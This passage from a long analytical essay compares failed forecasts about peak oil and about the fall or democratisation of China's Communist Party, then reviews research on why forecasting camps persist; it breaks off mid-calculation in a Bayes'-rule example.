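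By his own account, Kaminski did not change his mind. He wrote that *The Long Emergency* had been "the peak oil bible" for him and many others. In 2017, after years of rising American oil output, he still criticised Schneider-Mayerson for supposing that society could avoid decline. He argued that social and economic factors can't create oil, which is true, but they had greatly increased the amount extracted.

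The commenter who comes closest to a change of mind on Peak Oil Barrel is Asklepias, who in 2026 recalled reading Deffeyes's book a few decades earlier. He wrote that Deffeyes had "impeccable credentials" but was "completely wrong", because he didn't realise that high prices would lead people to invent new ways of extracting oil. Asklepias now expects a peak around the middle of the century. His explanation is good, but he doesn't say whether the book had ever convinced him.

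Another commenter, Kengeo, replied that conventional oil had peaked in almost every country between 2010 and 2015, so "being 5-10 years off seems pretty reasonable". He was redefining the peak as one in conventional oil and also defending the timing as close enough. An error of that size might be reasonable for a forecaster who had allowed for it, but Deffeyes had named a day in 2005 and said he was 99% confident. A third commenter wondered what "psychological needs" brought an optimist to the site, and a fourth, who sides with the optimists, said he had long wondered the same about people who think oil is about to run out.

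Someone calling himself Fair Economist had offered a more careful revision on Econbrowser in 2013. He argued that Hubbert's curve assumes a constant price, and that prices had been steady enough for it to work until about 2004. After that, he wrote, the old theory "no longer applies", and prices would have to keep rising just to keep output level. This was a proper update, since he explained why the theory had failed and made a new, testable prediction, but that prediction also turned out to be wrong. Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaged about $112 a barrel in 2012. At the start of 2026 oil cost about $60, a much larger fall after inflation, and the world was producing 11 million barrels a day more.

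### The optimists' misses

That fall in price also changes the verdict on Hamilton's comparison of Pickens and Yergin. He was right in 2013 that Pickens had been closer on price, and he could have added that Heinberg's camp was winning the wider argument. Heinberg had reported an estimate that new projects needed about $100 a barrel to be worthwhile, and a reader of Hamilton's blog thought it "elementary logic" that oil brought to market by high prices couldn't lower those prices. Prices then collapsed in late 2014. The war has since lifted them above $90, but that reflects the blockade and isn't evidence of what oil costs to extract.

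The optimists made mistakes too. In July 2005 Yergin wrote that world production capacity could grow from 85 to 101 million barrels a day by 2010. At the end of 2012 actual output was 89.3 million. Capacity can exceed output, but with oil above $100 producers had a strong incentive to use what they had, so most of the 12 million barrels a day of difference was probably capacity that never existed. Pickens was wrong in the other direction, saying that the world couldn't produce more than 84 million barrels a day when it was already producing 85 million.

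Heinberg listed other forecasts that proved wrong. He wrote that the IEA and two US agencies forecast around 1998 that the world would produce 120 million barrels a day by 2020, at $20 a barrel in 1998 dollars. The EIA forecast about 40 billion barrels a year, which is closer to 110 million a day. But supply was still just under 108 million at the end of 2025, and the price had been above $20 in 1998 dollars for most of the time since the forecasts.

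Hamilton's sharpest criticism was of forecasts for Saudi oil production. In 2005 the Saudi oil minister, Ali al-Naimi, said the country would be able to produce 12.5 million barrels a day by 2009, might later reach 15 million, and could hold such a level for 30 to 50 years. By early 2013 the Saudis had more drilling rigs at work than two years before, but their output had recently dropped by almost as much as America's had risen. Hamilton couldn't tell whether they were unwilling or unable to produce more. Either way, he wrote, those who had promised continued growth from 2005 levels had proved "dead wrong".

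Ovi's figures for the three largest producers imply that Saudi Arabia was producing about 10.7 million barrels a day in February 2026. That is well short of al-Naimi's figure, although the kingdom may have been able to produce more, since it often limits output to support the price. But the great Saudi fields had not collapsed either, which counts against the investment banker Matthew Simmons, who argued in his 2005 book *Twilight in the Desert* that they were close to decline.

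In August 2005 the New York Times columnist John Tierney, inspired by Simon's wager with Ehrlich, challenged Simmons to a bet on the price of oil, then about $65 a barrel. Simmons bet $5,000 that it would average at least $200 over 2010, in 2005 dollars. Simon's widow, Rita, took half of Tierney's side. Tierney reported at the end of 2010 that the average had been just under $80, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died that August, and the colleagues handling his affairs agreed that he had lost.

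Simmons lost heavily, but his target was very hard to reach. Oil was still about 9% more expensive after inflation than when the two men made the bet, so he would have won on Ehrlich's terms, which required only that prices rise. Yergin would also have lost a bet on his own forecast. According to Heinberg, Yergin said in 2004 that oil would stay at $40 for the next 15 years. For 2010, Simmons's figure was nearly three times the real price and Yergin's was a little over half of it. Yet Yergin kept pointing out that forecasts of a peak had failed for a century.

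### A peak in demand

Most forecasters who now talk about peak oil mean that demand will fall as people switch to electric cars and other ways of heating their homes. This camp is optimistic about technology, and it too has predicted when the peak will come. In 2023 the IEA's main scenario had demand reaching 102 million barrels a day by the late 2020s and then slipping to 97 million by mid-century, as The Edge Singapore reported. In 2024 all three of the agency's scenarios had demand peaking before 2030.

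The IEA was less confident of a peak in its 2025 World Energy Outlook. It revived a scenario that counts only policies already in force, in which oil demand climbs to 113 million barrels a day by 2050, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* reports that the agency did so after pressure from the Trump administration. The IEA's main scenario still had demand peaking around 2030, but falling more gently afterwards. BP changed its forecast more, moving the peak from 2025 to 2030 in a single year, according to MyFinanceReporter's *Energy Transition Slows as BP Pushes Back Oil Demand Peak* (2025).

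The IEA published its latest outlook on 19 November 2026. *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history'* (Evans, 2026) reports that the main scenarios changed little despite the war. In them, oil demand still peaks by 2030 and is just over 101 million barrels a day in 2035. In a new case, in which governments respond to the war by electrifying faster, demand falls to 97 million by 2035 and 85 million by 2050. The agency's expected peak date has barely moved since 2023. OPEC, whose members sell oil, forecasts no peak before 2050 and raised its long-term demand forecast slightly in June, according to *OPEC sticks to robust oil demand outlook, sees no peak to 2050* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

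The war complicates this test as well. Demand is shrinking in 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID*, but largely because people can't get oil or can't afford it. The IEA expects demand to grow by 2.4 million barrels a day in 2027. If demand doesn't grow, and output never regains its February 2026 level, both Turiel and the IEA will be able to claim they foresaw the peak. Once tankers can pass freely through the strait, the price would help show which was right. Oil that stayed expensive would suggest producers couldn't supply more, as Turiel expects, while cheap oil would suggest buyers wanted less.

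## China forecasts, 1989 to 2026

Oil forecasters agreed on what they were counting, but people who argued about China were predicting different events. Some thought the Communist Party would fall, some that it would allow more freedom as the country grew richer, and some that it would carry on much as before. The first group are the pessimists here and the second the optimists. The labels describe what people expected to happen to the existing state, though many of the pessimists would have welcomed the Party's fall.

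After the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, many observers expected the Party to collapse, as communist governments in Europe did that year and the next. According to the Lowy Institute's *Shambaugh's China disaster scenario examined*, they were wrong, and China began a second phase of economic liberalisation in 1992. The historian Jeffrey Wasserstrom, in *The Autocrats' Learning Curve*, suggests that the Party survived partly because its fall seemed so inevitable. If he is right, presumably the Party's leaders took the warning, and a forecast of collapse can make collapse less likely.

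Some observers remained pessimistic about China during the economic boom. In 1994 the journalist Richard Hornik called the boom "more mirage than miracle" in *Foreign Affairs*, and in 1995 the sociologist Jack Goldstone published "The Coming Chinese Collapse", six years before Chang used nearly the same title. Both articles appear in a forum thread titled *China May 'Crash' in Next 9 to 12 Months, Faber Says*.

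### Insolvent banks and the World Trade Organization

Chang started out as an optimist. He told WORLD's *Eye on China* in 2024 that when he and his wife moved to China in 1996, she phoned her mother to say that the country was "not communist anymore", and he agreed. He changed his mind while living and working there, as he saw that the old system was still in place. The best-known pessimist in the dispute had already switched camps once, although the only evidence is his own recollection almost thirty years later.

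In October 2001 the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published a debate about Chang's book. In *What If Chang Is Right?*, the political scientist June Teufel Dreyer summarised how he expected the Party to fall. State-owned banks held more than 90% of the country's deposits and were hopelessly insolvent. Economists knew this, but ordinary savers apparently did not. When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), it would have to stop subsidising inefficient industries and follow stricter accounting rules, which would expose the losses. Savers would demand their money back, and Chang doubted that soldiers would shoot people for asking for their life savings.

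Chang (2001), in *Chang's Reply*, expected the collapse "within a decade and maybe within five years". He thought protest could now spread quickly, because text messages had just helped bring down the president of the Philippines. He also predicted trouble when the Party changed its leaders, as the leadership was already split. But when Hu Jintao took over from Jiang Zemin as Party leader in 2002, the Party held together.

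Chang accused the experts who expected the regime to survive of timidity, remarking that no one "has ever been fired for extrapolating". Extrapolation beat expert forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments, though it misses rare upheavals. Chang called the end of the People's Republic inevitable. The historian Arthur Waldron was less certain, and in *China 2001 vs USSR 1981* (2001) he described the possibility of a surprise on the scale of the Soviet collapse as "rather large".

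### Objections made before the deadline

Chang had critics at the time. In the same debate, Robert Sutter argued in *The Chinese Regime Will Endure* that discontented groups could endanger the Party only if they communicated across large areas, formed alliances, and found leaders willing to challenge the regime and able to win popular support. The Party would also have to respond badly, and Sutter thought it was too watchful for that, as its crackdown on the Falun Gong religious movement had shown. Chang answered that alliances can form quickly and that one determined person might be enough.

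Dreyer accepted that the Party might fall, but doubted that life would then improve. The Party had been good at preventing rival organisations from emerging, and its opponents, from democracy activists to Islamic militants, agreed on little except their dislike of it. In *Imminent Collapse or Tolerable Instability?*, the Taiwanese sociologist Jieh-min Wu (2002) argued that this was a reason to expect the Party to last, because people who see no acceptable replacement will put up with a government they dislike and look after their own interests.

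Wu also complained that Chang had never defined "collapse", which could mean a change of regime, the break-up of the state or social chaos. Chang was clearer in his publicity for the book, where he forecast that the Party would not be running China by the end of the decade, which anyone could check. Later, the forecast was described differently. WORLD's interviewer asked Chang why he had wrongly predicted that the economy would collapse by 2011, and he answered without correcting that description.

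Nicholas Lardy (2002), in *China and the WTO*, tested the economic half of the argument. Chang distrusted official growth figures, and Lardy, an economist at the Brookings Institution, agreed that provincial officials exaggerated theirs, so he looked for numbers that officials had no reason to inflate. Customs officers had to hand over the tariffs they collected, so they would not overstate imports. Recorded imports rose by 70% between 1997 and 2001, and lower tariffs explained at most a fifth of that. Government revenue rose by 90% over the same period. Better tax collection could account for some of this rise, but an economy in a severe slump would be unlikely to produce both results.

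Lardy's argument about jobs was stronger still. Chang expected foreign competition to cause mass unemployment after China joined the WTO in December 2001. By then China had already cut its average tariff by more than three-quarters from the 1982 peak and abolished nine-tenths of its import quotas and licences. State employers had shed 34 million jobs in four years, almost a third of their workforce. The Party had therefore survived most of the shock before the period Chang's forecast covered. Lardy added one condition, that other countries keep buying Chinese goods, and they did.

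### Why the bad loans did not bring down the banks

Chang was right that the banks had made enormous bad loans. But the Australian economist Saul Eslake (2020), in *How vulnerable is China*, explains why this need not cause a collapse. Most of the debt is what state-owned companies owe to state-owned banks, so he treats the companies and banks as entries on opposite sides of one parent company's balance sheet.

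Suppose a state bank lends 100 yuan of its customers' savings to a state factory, which then fails. The bank still owes its customers 100 yuan and has nothing to pay them with. The government, which owns both, can cancel the factory's loan and give the bank 100 yuan from its reserves, so that the state bears the loss instead of the savers. Savers who expect such a rescue won't rush to withdraw their money, even if they learn that the bank is insolvent.

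Beijing rescued its banks in the late 1990s and again between 2003 and 2005, using its foreign exchange reserves. The first rescue came before Chang's book, so he had evidence that the government could repair the banks without losing power. Rescues could stop working if bad debts outgrew the state's ability to cover them, which Chang now argues has happened.

### Chang after his deadlines

Chang's "five years" ended in 2006 and his decade in 2011. In *Foreign Policy* in December 2011, he wrote "So, yes, my prediction was wrong" (quoted in China-US Focus, 2015). He added "Bet on it" to a new prediction that the Party would fall in 2012.

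His first deadline shows how bold that was. Suppose someone in 2001 had been 90% sure that the Party would fall within ten years, with the same risk in every year that it survived. If r is the yearly risk, then

(1 − r)^10 = 0.1

and r is about 21%. Even this very confident pessimist would have given 2012 only about one chance in five, and ten years without a collapse should have made her less sure that the risk was so high. To bet on 2012, Chang needed fresh evidence that the risk had jumped. He may have thought he had some, because Chang's list of articles shows that on the same day he published one about Wukan, a village whose residents had just driven out their local officials.

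The Party survived 2012 too, and Chang kept expecting a collapse. In 2015 he asked in *Forbes* whether we had just heard the "death rattle" of China's economy (American Diplomacy, *Is China Cracking Up*, 2015). During a later wave of street protests, a radio host asked him when the Party would fall. Chang replied, "Well, I've been wrong on that", and called himself probably the worst person in the world to ask, but he still said the protesters would eventually win (Clay & Buck, *Gordon Chang Sees the End of China's Communist Party*).

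In 2024 Chang explained to WORLD why his forecast had failed. He had assumed that foreign companies and governments would enforce their rights under WTO rules, and they had not. Then, he said, the 2008 downturn gave the regime "a new lease on life", because the regime borrowed heavily to stimulate growth. The first reason is a good one, since it identifies a specific assumption that proved wrong. The second cannot explain why the Party was still secure in 2006. It is also odd, because a world recession should bring down a regime whose banks are insolvent. If the regime came out of the recession stronger, it was sturdier than he had thought. Chang instead concluded that the new debts are now too large to resolve without a crash.

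Chang (2025) wrote that Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, had lost substantial influence and could be deposed. *China 2025 Outlook Review* (2026), by the consultancy SinoInsider, found that Xi had stayed firmly in control all year, despite endless rumours in the Chinese diaspora press. SinoInsider graded its own forecasts for 2025 and counted 27 of 32 as correct. One of them was that the Party was unlikely to change its propaganda about Xi much, the sort of extrapolation Chang had mocked. The score means little unless we know how hard the questions were, but SinoInsider was right about Xi's position.

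Chang no longer gives a year for the Party's fall. In May 2026 he told Jan Jekielek (2026), in *Gordon Chang Breaks Down Trump-Xi Summit and What's Next*, that China was "a rapidly failing society" whose economy might be shrinking, and that in a couple of years even its propaganda could not hide the decline. That forecast can be checked in 2028. He also conceded that China had probably been a superpower "in a sense" ten years earlier. That was a year after he published his "death rattle" article, and by then the Party should have been gone according to the forecast he made in 2001.

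Chang has added a second thesis, that China is planning to destroy the United States. A government can be both fragile and dangerous, and Chang argues that the Chinese government's insecurity makes it aggressive. But the two theses together are hard to test, because he can read either weakness or strength as confirmation. Chinese state media mock commentators who warn of the China threat on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and of China's collapse on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. The state-media site Huanqiu (环球网) made the joke in July in its editorial *特朗普点名批评章家敦，释放一个明确信号* (2026), after President Trump had criticised Chang by name twice in three months and called him too negative.

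### Later pessimists

David Shambaugh was harder for China specialists to dismiss than Chang, a lawyer with a provocative book. Shambaugh directed the China Policy Program at George Washington University and had published nineteen academic books on China. In March 2015 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that China's political system was beginning to crack up. *American Diplomacy* described his forecast as worth attention because he was "not given to hyperbole". Shambaugh admitted that earlier forecasts of this kind had often failed. He had put his reputation at risk by moving from the mainstream towards the pessimists. That is better evidence of a change of mind than a lifelong pessimist's latest warning, but it does not show that he was right. He gave no year for the collapse, and the Party is still in power more than eleven years later.

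In 2012 Minxin Pei, a Chinese-American political scientist, predicted that the Party would fall and China would become democratic in ten to fifteen years, according to Journal of Diplomacy's *China Collapsing?* (2015). That window opened in 2022 and closes in 2027, so his prediction has not yet failed. He also argued that one-party states rarely last beyond their seventh decade in power. China's has lasted 77 years, so either it is an exception or the rule is less useful than it seemed. Pei belongs to both camps because he expected the collapse that Chang predicted and the democracy that optimists hoped for.

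The student editor who wrote that article concluded that he didn't know when the Party would fall but that "nothing lasts forever". That is surely correct, but because it gives no date, no event could prove it wrong.

Newer pessimists have gone further than Chang. In *Why 'China doomers' are almost always wrong*, a column in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, Alex Lo quotes the American commentator Peter Zeihan, who expects the Chinese economy to be finished in ten years and the state in ten or twenty. Lo replies that official and academic estimates show the economy growing even through most of the Mao years, despite the great famine. His argument counts against the idea that a disaster must end the economy, but growth estimates don't measure human suffering, and tens of millions of people starved in the famine.

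A more moderate view is that China's power is near its peak and that its problems will soon begin to weigh it down. In November 2020, the naval analyst Andrew Erickson and Gabriel Collins advised the United States and its allies to "Hold the Line through 2035", which gives observers a date by which the danger should have eased. But as with oil output, nobody can tell a peak in power from a pause until well after the peak has passed.

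The pessimist camp is still gaining members. In October 2026, Sharma and Subramanian (2026) warned in *Is a Chinese implosion looming?* that China was heading for an economic and political "perfect storm". They also claimed that few people dared to speculate about it in public, but Chang's published forecasts suggest that the subject is not taboo.

### Rowen's date for a freer China

The leading optimist was Henry Rowen, a Stanford economist and former US defence official. In 1996 he predicted in *The National Interest* that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, would call China at least "Partly Free" by 2015. In a short version published by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, he argued that richer countries are generally freer, apart from those that depend on oil, and that China's output per person would reach about $7,000 by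 2015 if it kept growing. At the time, Freedom House gave China zero on a scale from zero to 100. Rowen expected China to score about 33 by 2015, as Taiwan had in 1984, shortly before it became a democracy.

In *The Growth of Freedoms in China*, Rowen (2001) carefully reported evidence both for and against his view. He reported that the number of Chinese lawyers had risen from about 3,000 at the start of the reforms to 110,000 in 1997. He argued that market economies need predictable rules and that people who get used to rules will want the government to obey them too. But he also noted that the conviction rate was 99.7%, that the police had sent at least 10,000 Falun Gong members to labour camps without trial, and that the ordinary courts had no jurisdiction over the Party, which he called a fundamental contradiction with the rule of law. He still expected economic growth to push the Party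 towards accepting the courts' authority.

In the same paper he changed his date to 2020, because he had recalculated China's income and now expected it to reach $7,500 per person, in 1998 dollars, in that year. He noted that the date "might appear" to be slipping by one year per year, but wrote that the slippage came from a correction to his arithmetic and not from any change in China. He was honest about the revision, though in April 2001 the date was still nineteen years away, as it had been in 1996.

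In the abstract of his 2007 essay, *When will the Chinese people be free?*, Rowen forecast that China would be Partly Free by 2015 after all and fully Free by 2025, although he acknowledged that it remained deep in Not Free territory. Freedom House scored countries from 1 (best) to 7 (worst) for political rights and for civil liberties, and averaged the two. China had 7 and 6, an average of 6.5, and needed an average of 5 to become Partly Free. So the two scores together had to improve by three points in eight years, after improving by one in the previous eleven.

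Neither forecast came true, as Freedom House has rated China Not Free throughout. In the Hoover Institution's *Empire of Illusion* (2025), the interviewer Peter Robinson said that Rowen had pushed his date back a decade. That is too harsh, because in 2007 Rowen kept 2015 as his date for Partly Free and added a bolder forecast for Free.

### Rich countries and free countries

Rowen listed three objections to his forecast in 2001: no strong theory explained why income and freedom go together, growth might fall short, and China might be an exception to the pattern. He had assumed growth of 4.5% a year per person, below the 6% average of the previous twenty years. China grew faster than either figure and passed his $7,500 threshold well before 2020. Slow growth therefore can't explain why the forecast failed, and the failure counts heavily against the link between income and freedom, at least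 for China.

His evidence for that link was that in 1998 all 31 countries with incomes above $7,500, excluding oil states, were at least Partly Free. That is a strong correlation, but it doesn't show that countries become free when they get rich. He also cited research by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and colleagues, who found that democracy becomes very secure above a certain income. Their finding suggests that the correlation could arise because democracies survive once they are rich, even if getting rich doesn't make countries democratic.

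Suppose every dictatorship, rich or poor, has a 2% chance of becoming a democracy each year. Poor democracies have a 6% chance a year of falling back into dictatorship, and rich democracies never fall back. In the long run, a quarter of poor countries will be democracies, since 2/(2 + 6) is 25%. If all the rich countries start as dictatorships, 64% will be democracies after fifty years and nearly all of them eventually. Wealth and freedom would be strongly linked even though wealth did not make dictatorships more likely to fall. A dictatorship that grew rich would have about a 32% chance of becoming a democracy within nineteen years, the time Rowen allowed in 1996. The numbers are invented, but they show that a sensible reader of the same data could have given his forecast much less than even odds.

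In the interview *Empire of Illusion*, the historian Frank Dikötter attributed Rowen's error to a failure, shared by many others, to see that "Chinese communism is communism". He noted that Deng Xiaoping had the Party's monopoly on power written into the constitution in 1982, so outsiders could have read the Party's intentions there. On this account, higher incomes do not lead to freedom when a ruling party is determined to prevent it. Dikötter also believes that China is fragile. He compared it to the Soviet Union, which was expected to overtake the American economy at a date that kept moving back until the country collapsed, but he did not say when China might do the same.

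*The Longest March* (2018) reran Rowen's forecasting model and found that it did not predict a democratic China before 2030–35. If so, Rowen was wrong about what his theory implied, and the theory has not yet been tested. But the finding gives no latest date, so a dictatorship in 2040 would not contradict the theory either.

Many scholars never shared Rowen's hopes. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Democratic China?* reported in the late 1990s that Robert Scalapino, a veteran American scholar of Asia, considered democracy in China "a distant prospect" because many Chinese feared that a change of regime would bring chaos. Sutter expected the regime to endure and its politics to become steadily more regular, with decisions less arbitrary and less dependent on one man. The second forecast proved too optimistic. It held for about a decade, but Xi has since concentrated power in his own hands, and in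 2018 China abolished the limit on presidential terms.

### The bet on trade

Based on his forecast, Rowen urged Washington in the Hoover Institution version to make China's normal trading status permanent, add no extra obstacles to its joining the WTO, and stop tying trade to political disputes. He described the result as a tacit deal in which "Washington bets that a rich China will become democratic". China joined the WTO but did not become democratic.

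People have argued ever since about whether this policy of engagement was a mistake, and the answer depends partly on what it was for. Rowen wanted China to be rich because he thought this would benefit the American economy and make China more democratic. Defenders can fairly say that a policy with several aims should not be judged on one of them, but they can't claim that nobody promised political change, because Rowen promised it with a date. If China would have stayed a dictatorship whatever Washington did, the forecast was still wrong, but the policy may have done little harm.

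WTO entry also mattered to Chang because he, like Rowen, believed that a Communist Party could not open its economy to the world and keep its monopoly on power. Rowen expected courts, newspapers and elections to weaken that monopoly gradually, while Chang expected it to collapse suddenly. China joined the WTO and grew rich, and the Party kept control. That outcome is stronger evidence against their shared belief than for either man's forecast over the other's. For a time their forecasts seemed to converge. In December 2011, when Chang moved his date to 2012, Small Wars Journal's *Abrupt change may be coming to China* (2011) drew attention to a new essay by Rowen called "China: Big Changes Coming Soon".

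### What the facts in 2026 say about the forecasts

Optimists about the economy did better than optimists about politics, but they were not clearly right. Chang's publicity in 2001 described a consensus that China's economy would be the world's largest within two decades. In 2026 it is still second to America's at market exchange rates, but it is already larger when measured by what money buys in each country. The consensus, as Chang described it, didn't specify a measure, so whether the forecast came true depends on which one is used. That choice matters as much here as it did in the reruns of Simon's bet with Ehrlich.

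Growth has slowed. SinoInsider judged that the economy worsened in 2025 despite new policies to revive it, and Chang thinks it could be contracting. Slow growth supports pessimists about the economy and makes it less likely that China will pull far ahead of America. It is much weaker evidence that the Party will fall, because the Party survived a slump in the late 1980s, the lay-offs of the late 1990s and the recession of 2008.

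| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowen | 1996 | China at least Partly Free | 2015 | Did not happen |
| Chang | 2001 | Party falls | 2006–2011 | Did not happen |
| Rowen | 2001 | China at least Partly Free | 2020 | Did not happen |
| Sutter | 2001 | Party endures | No date | Correct so far |
| Rowen | 2007 | China Free | 2025 | Did not happen |
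| Chang | 2011 | Party falls | 2012 | Did not happen |
| Pei | 2012 | Party falls, democracy follows | 2022–2027 | Has not happened; one year left |
| Shambaugh | 2015 | System cracks up | No date | Has not happened |
| Chang | 2026 | Decline too plain to hide | About 2028 | Open |

### How the forecasters responded

Chang has made a stated concession at least twice, in 2011 and again when the radio host pressed him. The first time, he also moved his predicted date by one year, and when that prediction failed he stopped naming years for the Party's fall. He has not conceded that his thesis was wrong. According to Common Dreams, a left-wing site hostile to him, he has helped write a plan for governing China after the Party falls. His move from "collapse" to "failing society" comes close to redefinition, since a society can fail for decades without its government falling, but he doesn't claim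 that he meant this in 2001.

Rowen revised his date before it arrived, which few forecasters do, but later reversed the revision. In 2007 he could have lowered his confidence, but he made a bolder forecast instead. His "Big Changes" essay may show that he had come to expect abrupt rather than gradual change, but he would still have been predicting the same outcome. He died in 2015, the year of his first deadline, so we can't know whether he would have conceded.

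Shambaugh abandoned a more moderate view before any of his own predictions had failed, so he was responding to other people's forecasts. He fits none of the five responses, and neither does Pei, whose deadline has not passed. Sutter and Lardy had little to retract on Chang's question, although Sutter was wrong about the drift away from one-man rule.

The Chinese state outlet Huanqiu claims a more prominent convert, Francis Fukuyama, the American theorist who argued around the end of the Cold War that liberal democracy had no serious rival left. Its editorial says he has recently acknowledged at least twice that the Chinese model works. Fukuyama could accept this and still expect democracy to win in the end, and a state outlet has good reason to overstate his concession.

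None of these people published two probabilities for the same event years apart, so a drop in confidence is the only response that can't be documented in this dispute. Chang came closest to showing one when he stopped giving dates, but he may have stopped because he was less sure of the outcome or because he was tired of interviewers bringing up his old date.

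## Why camps last: explanations proposed since the 1970s

Readers cannot tell from Chang's articles why he stopped naming dates. Researchers have offered four kinds of explanation for why camps outlast their failed forecasts: people misjudge evidence, audiences reward them for keeping their views, those who change their minds leave the camp, or both sides reason well from different assumptions. Several of these could be true of one camp, but an outsider needs to know which matters most. They should give less weight to a camp's confidence if its members misjudge evidence, and should seek out former members if the people who learned something have left.

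### Errors of reasoning

Lord, Ross and Lepper reported the classic experiment in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They recruited 48 undergraduates, half in favour of capital punishment and half against, and gave each two invented studies, one finding that executions deter crime and the other that they don't. After reading a study's result and then its methods and criticisms, the students rated how much their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8.

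Supporters rated the quality of the study on their own side 1.5 and that of the opposing study −1.6, and opponents also preferred the study that agreed with them. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against, so the same mixed evidence seemed to have pushed the two groups further apart.

Guess and Coppock (2018) repeated the procedure online in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* and got the same pattern, with larger reported shifts. But they doubted that people can accurately report how far their views have moved. So they randomly gave 686 people different pairs of studies (two finding deterrence, two finding the opposite, one of each, or inconclusive ones) and then asked for their current view. Among both supporters and opponents, those who had read two studies finding deterrence believed in it about one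 point more, on a seven-point scale, than those who had read two finding the opposite. Across this experiment and two others, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence.

People still say that mixed evidence has strengthened their views, but there is little sign that contrary evidence actually does. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that true polarisation was "a real but infrequent outcome". *Confronting Core Issues* (2025) tested the views people care about most with arguments a language model wrote against each participant's position, and found polarisation only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. None of the participants had spent thirty years defending a thesis in print, so these experiments can't rule out that Ehrlich or Chang reacted differently.

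But a camp can last without such a backlash. If the same evidence moves both sides one point in the same direction, they remain as far apart as before. Tetlock's hedgehogs also mostly moved in the right direction, but only a fifth as far as they should have.

The lopsided judgement found in the two studies did hold up in later tests, and it has parallels in all three disputes. Simon's followers found fault with inflation-adjusted prices only after those prices had begun to favour Ehrlich. Chang distrusted official growth figures that contradicted his view. Checking unwelcome evidence harder can be reasonable, but it is a mistake to find a flaw and then not look for better evidence. Campbell and Laherrère had good reason to distrust OPEC's reserve figures, and Lardy, who shared Chang's doubts about official growth, went on to look for better numbers.

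### What audiences reward

An expert can live off one great prediction for a long time, according to an article that the economist John Cochrane (2014) quoted with approval. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, examines what such a success indicates about the expert, using the Wall Street Journal's survey of about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005. Denrell and Fang called a forecast extreme if it was 20% above or below the average, and compared each economist's correct extreme forecasts with his or her overall accuracy (Keohane, *That guy who called the big one?*, 2011).

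*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the economist with six correct extreme forecasts, more than any other, had the worst record in the survey. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

Forecasters who often predict crises can look better than careful ones, mostly because of arithmetic. Suppose crises come in two years out of twenty. A forecaster who predicts one every year catches both and raises eighteen false alarms. A more careful forecaster predicts a crisis in only two of the years and is right once. Anyone who remembers only successes will think the first forecaster is twice as good. In Denrell and Fang's laboratory studies, people did remember the bold predictions that came true.

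Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, became famous for warning in 2006 of the recession that followed. Keohane reports that Roubini then expected oil to stay below $40 throughout 2009, but it ended the year near $80. He also expected the S&P 500 share index to fall below 600, but it closed the year above 1,115.

Hubbert's forecast of the American peak was a success of this kind for the peak oil camp. Forty years later, it still lent credibility to forecasts of a world peak. Simon's admirers had the 1980 bet, which he won in one of the worst decades for Ehrlich's side. Chang had no successful forecast of his own, though the Soviet collapse gave similar support to anyone who doubted that communist parties could last.

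Denrell and Fang's result doesn't show that rewards cause bold forecasts. Denrell says he chose this survey because its participants had no incentive to be optimistic, and NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* attributes the bold calls to people overreacting to the latest signal. Batchelor's growth forecasters give better evidence of a commercial motive, since each firm kept its optimistic or pessimistic lean for years even though it could see its competitors' figures.

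The explanation based on rewards also fits famous members better than ordinary ones. The readers who stockpiled goods for peak oil earned no speaking fees, and their friends mocked them. Monbiot had more to lose by admitting he was wrong, but he admitted it in his own column.

### Members who leave

A camp can keep the same average opinion while its doubters leave, as the example of 100 people in the first section showed. If a camp loses only 4% of its members every year and replaces them with believers, it will look the same after 25 years, but only 36% of the original members will still be there.

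The end of the peak oil movement fits this explanation well, since its followers could drop the belief quietly. The people who still post on Peak Oil Barrel are largely those who stayed interested in the question. Dorothy Martin's group also broke up after the predicted flood did not come, and scholars went on to study the sects that had lasted.

New members affect how long a camp lasts as much as leavers do. Shambaugh joined the pessimists about China fourteen years after Chang's book, and other writers were still joining in 2026. None of them had made Chang's 2001 forecast.

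Selection can't explain why the best-known people stayed in their camps, though. Ehrlich defended his thesis for more than half a century, Campbell was forecasting an oil peak from 1989 until at least 2018, and Chang has expected the Party to fall since 2001.

### Disagreement without error

Economists have a strong argument that two reasonable people should not go on disagreeing. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

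In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call someone's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". Suppose Ann and Bob both think there is a 50% chance that a bank is insolvent. Each then reads a different confidential report that has an 80% chance of being right. Ann's says the bank is insolvent, so she moves to 80%. Bob's says it is sound, so he moves to 20%. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other must have read. The reports cancel out, and both return to 50%.

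Aumann's agreement theorem deals with private information, which played a small part in these disputes. Simon and Ehrlich, for example, could read the same price tables. The main exception was the Petroconsultants database, which Campbell and Laherrère had studied and most of their critics had not. By Aumann's reasoning, the critics should have given the two geologists' figures extra weight, and the geologists should have revised their views substantially when the database's new owner disagreed with them.

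Elsewhere the two sides differed mainly in their priors. These differences should eventually stop mattering if both sides keep seeing the same informative evidence, but this standard argument assumes that they agree on what the evidence means.

Clara and Daniel both start at 50% that a country's economy is fragile. They then watch its debt grow for a year without a crisis. Clara thinks this had a probability of 0.6 if the economy is fragile and 0.4 if it is sound. Daniel thinks 0.3 and 0.7. By Bayes' rule,

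Clara: 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

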